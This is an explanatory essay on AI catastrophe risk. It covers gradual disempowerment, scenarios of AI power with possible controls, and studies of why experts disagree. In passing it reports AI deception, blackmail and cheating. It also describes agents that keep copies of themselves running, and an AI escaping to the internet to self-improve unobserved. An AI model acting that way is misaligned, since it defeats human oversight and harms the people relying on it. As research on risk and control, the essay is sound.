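Amodei also starts from the fact that models learn from human writing, but reaches the more worrying conclusion that a model could turn against people without having a biological drive. Human writing includes many stories about AI rebelling against humanity, and a model might learn to behave like the AI in them. It might take a moral idea to extremes and decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals. Or it might conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players.

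Amodei agrees with Heylighen that present models don't pursue a single goal at all costs, and rejects the claim that training inevitably makes them seek power, but notes that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating. Heylighen's account also fits a chatbot that waits for the next question better than an agent that works for days and was rewarded for results during training. Selection could also produce something like a drive. If some agents tended to keep copies of themselves running, they would become more common than those that didn't, whatever their developers intended.

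### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without a takeover if economies, governments and cultures no longer depended on them. These systems serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems can't function without human workers and soldiers. AI that replaces people could weaken both kinds of influence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* counts this gradual handover among the ways humanity could become extinct or permanently lose power.

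A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to work. If it got most of its money by taxing AI companies, and machines did the work of its police and army, it could ignore a general strike. Losing human control in one area can also lead to losing it in another. The owners of AI could use their wealth to influence politics, and the resulting laws could make them wealthier still.

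In this account, people can lose control gradually without any AI disobeying them, so an off switch wouldn't solve the problem. If people handed over to AI a tenth of their remaining decisions each year, after 20 years they would make only 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, of the decisions they once made, without a dramatic change in any single year. But a slow process also leaves time for ordinary political measures, such as requiring human approval for certain decisions or giving every citizen a share of the profits from AI.

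In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions over to AI. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

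Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called the accusation of wanting to surrender human free will "absurd" and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

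The distinction is reasonable, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument shows why it may be hard to apply. Deciding who gets a loan, a job interview or a hospital bed is also a task. If AI made nearly all such decisions, it would do much of the work of governing society, even if nobody had voted for this. Drexler's expectation that people will keep strategic decisions for themselves faces the same difficulty, since many small decisions can add up to a strategy.

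Gradual disempowerment requires people to let it continue even though they can see it happening. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, people could ask them for warnings and for help in organising a response. Voters would also greatly outnumber the owners of AI companies. These advantages might be enough to stop the process if people acted while governments still depended on them, but stopping it would be much harder afterwards.

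### Less powerful AI, but not always less risk

Dropping the assumption that an AI has godlike powers doesn't always lower the estimated risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a godlike AI will exist this century, and a 50% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it did. This adds 5 percentage points to their estimate. If they also think there is a 60% chance that a vast population of human-level AIs will exist, and a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it did, this adds about 6 points. The weaker systems contribute more to the total because they are much more likely to exist. They may also arrive sooner, and people may trust them with more.

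| Description | Assumed powers | Main route to catastrophe | Control that could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One all-powerful agent | Nearly unlimited knowledge and power | It takes over at the first opportunity | Acceptable goals, before it gains its powers |
| Population of human-level or expert systems (Karnofsky, Amodei) | Skills of human experts or somewhat better, in millions of copies | The copies coordinate against people, or people misuse them | Monitoring their communications, limiting their chips and property, and controlling who can give them orders |
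| Bounded services (Drexler) | Superhuman at nearly every task, but with no overall goal | Misuse, or someone builds a dangerous agent | Limits on each service, checks between different services, and human decisions on strategy |
| Collectives of agents (Genewein and colleagues) | Superhuman only as a group | The group does harm that no member planned | Tests of whole groups, readable messages, and rules that agents can enforce |
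| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | Superhuman understanding, no goals or means of acting | Someone turns it into an agent, or others build agents without it | Training that ignores the effects of its answers, and compulsory guardrails for agents |
| Humanist superintelligence (Microsoft) | Superhuman in chosen fields | Misuse within a field, or competitors that drop the limits | Restricted access, tests in each field, and rules for all companies |
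| Systems without drives (Heylighen) | Broad knowledge, goals only from users | Misuse, harmful methods and flattery | Guardrails, ethical training, and deliberate attempts to find weaknesses |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Good and cheap enough to replace people | Institutions stop needing people | Laws that keep people in decisions and give them a share of wealth |

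## Do these assumptions explain why experts disagree about preventing catastrophe?

Studies suggest that experts disagree about AI risk partly because they disagree about what AI will be able to do. Someone who pictures a collection of obedient services will worry less about a takeover than someone who pictures one all-powerful agent. But experts also disagree about what goals AI will have and how well people will respond, and some who expect equally capable AI give very different estimates of the danger.

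### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of the 1,090 people invited. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Respondents who thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI were also more likely to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, and that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". In the opposite view, AI is an "uncontrollable agent" that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

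These are correlations between statements, so they don't show that each expert belongs to one camp or the other. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

Many respondents did not know the basic concepts of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the usual reason for expecting an AI to resist shutdown, but 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. A third knew as little about the alignment problem, and 58% knew as little about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI more capable than its supervisors.

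Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The contrast was sharper over whether people could always turn AI off, which only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight believed, compared with 41% of the others.

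That is about 4 out of 26 people, compared with 35 out of 85. Some of the 26 were probably safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship for people working on AI safety. The safety researchers' published averages fit a group of seven and imply that none of them agreed about the off switch. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out gives 4 out of 19, or 21%. The gap might still be real, but with so few people it could be chance.

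None of the nine statements is about how powerful an AI would be. The survey can therefore link fear of catastrophe to views about goals and off switches, but it can't show whether assumptions about power explain those views.

### What podcast guests argue about

For *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used three language models to extract arguments about AI from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The arguments included 209 conclusions about existential risk. The models classified 87 as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral, and listed the premises behind each, including some the speaker left unstated.

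The models then compared the two sides:

1. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs.
2. They asked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. In 82% of the pairs, the answer was no.
3. In those pairs, they looked for premises that contradicted each other.
4. They marked a contradiction as a "root" if settling the others would not remove it.

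On average, 40.1% of the roots of disagreement were about what causes what, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about facts, 11.1% about values and 4.0% about definitions. So speakers disagreed mostly about how AI would behave and what would happen, and much less about which outcomes would be good.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually, so developers can add safeguards as they go, and that people could use good AI systems against any that went rogue. Yampolskiy argued that nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe. In the models' analysis, their disagreement comes down to three questions: whether progress will be gradual enough for safety work to keep up, whether good AIs could make a failure recoverable, and whether past success in countering new technologies is a guide to a danger that allows no second attempt. The answers to the last two depend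 heavily on how powerful the agent is, because a failure is recoverable only if the first AI to go wrong can't defeat everyone at once.

The method matches premises less reliably than this result suggests. For the first root, the models contrasted LeCun's forecast of gradual progress with Yampolskiy's forecast that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, though both could be true. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but this tested only the extraction, not the matching.

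Koçak and colleagues also catalogued 70 causal mechanisms that speakers relied on, and counted the chains of reasoning that used each one. They grouped the mechanisms under five broad questions, which mix the agent's powers with its goals. Sorting the mechanisms by the step that each mainly depends on gives these rough totals:

| Main point at issue | Optimistic chains | Pessimistic chains |
|---|---|---|
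| The agent's powers | 7 | 26 |
| Timing and speed of progress | 18 | 20 |
| Human response | 10 | 14 |
| The agent's goals | 17 | 19 |
| Other, such as misuse, AI as our successor, or standards of evidence | 49 | 36 |

Powers are the main point in 33 of the 216 chains, timing in 38 and human response in 24. Sorting the chains involves judgement, because many mechanisms combine several points. The most common pessimistic mechanism, found in 14 chains, is that a vastly more capable AI with the wrong goals would displace humanity. It is counted under goals here, but moving it to powers would raise the pessimists' total in the powers row from 26 to 40.

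Pessimists argue from the agent's powers far more often than optimists argue against them. The optimists' most common argument, with 10 chains, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Others argue that the real danger is human misuse (8 chains), or that AI would have no wish to dominate because it is designed by people rather than shaped by evolution (6 chains). Only a few optimists argued that a superintelligence would be too weak to wipe us out. One said that it would depend on human infrastructure and would die out if civilisation collapsed. Whether the agent's powers would be merely superior, sufficient or unlimited therefore matters a great deal to the pessimists' case, but optimists seldom dispute it.

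Some pairs of experts disagreed about what counts as a serious argument. The investor Marc Andreessen called the case for existential risk unfalsifiable, and said it contradicts itself by imagining an AI able to destroy the world but easily derailed by a bug. Yudkowsky described a specific way an AI could find security flaws, reach the internet and improve itself unobserved. A better estimate of an AI's powers would not settle whether a scenario like this counts as evidence.

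The totals also depend on whom Lex Fridman invites and what he asks them. A guest who never mentions an AI's physical limits may accept or reject them, and may not have been asked about them.

### The same forecast of AI, but different forecasts of catastrophe

An earlier project asked both sides directly about capability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in 2024, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI worked together for eight weeks in 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers chose the two groups because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them can't be used to estimate how much experts in general disagree.

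The groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. But the sceptics gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100, and the concerned group gave almost the same chance, 88%. Powerful AI here meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

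If a catastrophe requires such AI, these medians imply that the chance of catastrophe once it exists is roughly

0.12 / 90 ≈ 0.13% for the sceptics, and

20 / 88 ≈ 23% for the concerned group.

The two groups agreed about when AI would outperform people at most cognitive work, so whether powerful AI will arrive this century explains none of the gap. Capability could still matter, because AI can meet this definition without being able to defeat humanity. The groups also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

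The institute found four main sources of disagreement. Two concern AI's powers and their timing: how long AI will take to become far more capable than people in every relevant domain, and whether killing everyone would still be difficult then. The other two are how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction and how well society will respond.

The difficulty of killing the last survivors seems to explain only part of the disagreement. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%. The concerned group's estimate was about 32 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points was wider, at 31 instead of about 20.

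*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the clearest example of how human response affects risk estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them gave the policy response to AI as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public concern had made governments more likely to slow or stop the research. This participant did not suggest that AI would be less capable.

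### Does capability drive fear, or fear drive the forecast?

Expecting very powerful AI may make people worried. But worry may also lead people to read more about AI safety, spend time with others who share their concern, and come to find accounts of very powerful AI more plausible. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using a survey taken at one time.

Field's survey included a small experiment. Respondents read one text chosen at random from a set of three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only the effect of reading a short passage, which is a poor substitute for years of study.

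The sceptical forecasters spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. This is strong evidence that their scepticism didn't come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, although unfamiliarity may matter for the experts in Field's survey who had never heard of instrumental convergence.

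Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents on other joint projects. When asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers classed as complicated.

Participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics said demonstrations of such abilities would influence them more than theoretical arguments. Progress in many ordinary AI capabilities seemed unlikely to change either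 group's mind much.

That matters because forecasters have underestimated such progress. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that systems from two Chinese companies had achieved perfect scores in July 2026. The superforecasters' prediction was less accurate than the experts', but someone who thinks AI will remain easy to switch off can accept that it has progressed faster than forecast and keep the same estimate of risk.

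The institute now follows a larger group over time. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that differences between experts account for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The other half is each expert's own uncertainty, which a survey would miss if it recorded only one number per person.

Two later rounds of the panel could help show whether panelists' capability forecasts or risk forecasts change first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeats a 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040 and includes a question about when AGI will arrive. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question about the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. Researchers can check which forecasts change first if the same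 people answer such questions repeatedly, but a third factor, such as a widely reported accident, could still change both.

### Agreeing about power and disagreeing about prevention

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts expert views into three doctrines, based on what experts expect advanced AI to lead to. Under the *dominance* doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the *extinction* doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence and die out or permanently lose power. Under the *replacement* doctrine, AI takes over much human work without ending civilisation or letting one actor defeat all the others.

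Assumptions about power separate the replacement doctrine from the dominance and extinction doctrines, which both expect superintelligence soon and expect it to be overwhelmingly powerful. Those two give opposite advice because they disagree about whether its operators could control it. The dominance doctrine assumes they could, which gives a government a reason to build it before its rivals do, while the extinction doctrine expects that winning this race would be a disaster for the winner too, because the winner couldn't control what it had built.

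People who agree about everything else can also disagree because their values differ. One podcast guest argued that extinction caused by AI would be less bad than extinction caused by a pandemic, because the AI would probably go on to do something interesting. Others argued that a universe without conscious minds would have no value. No forecast could settle this disagreement, but such arguments were rare in the podcast data.

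People can also disagree about the odds and still want the same precautions. Several of the institute's sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy response as a 25% chance. With eight billion people, even the lower figure means an expected

0.01 × 0.6 × 8 billion = 48 million deaths.
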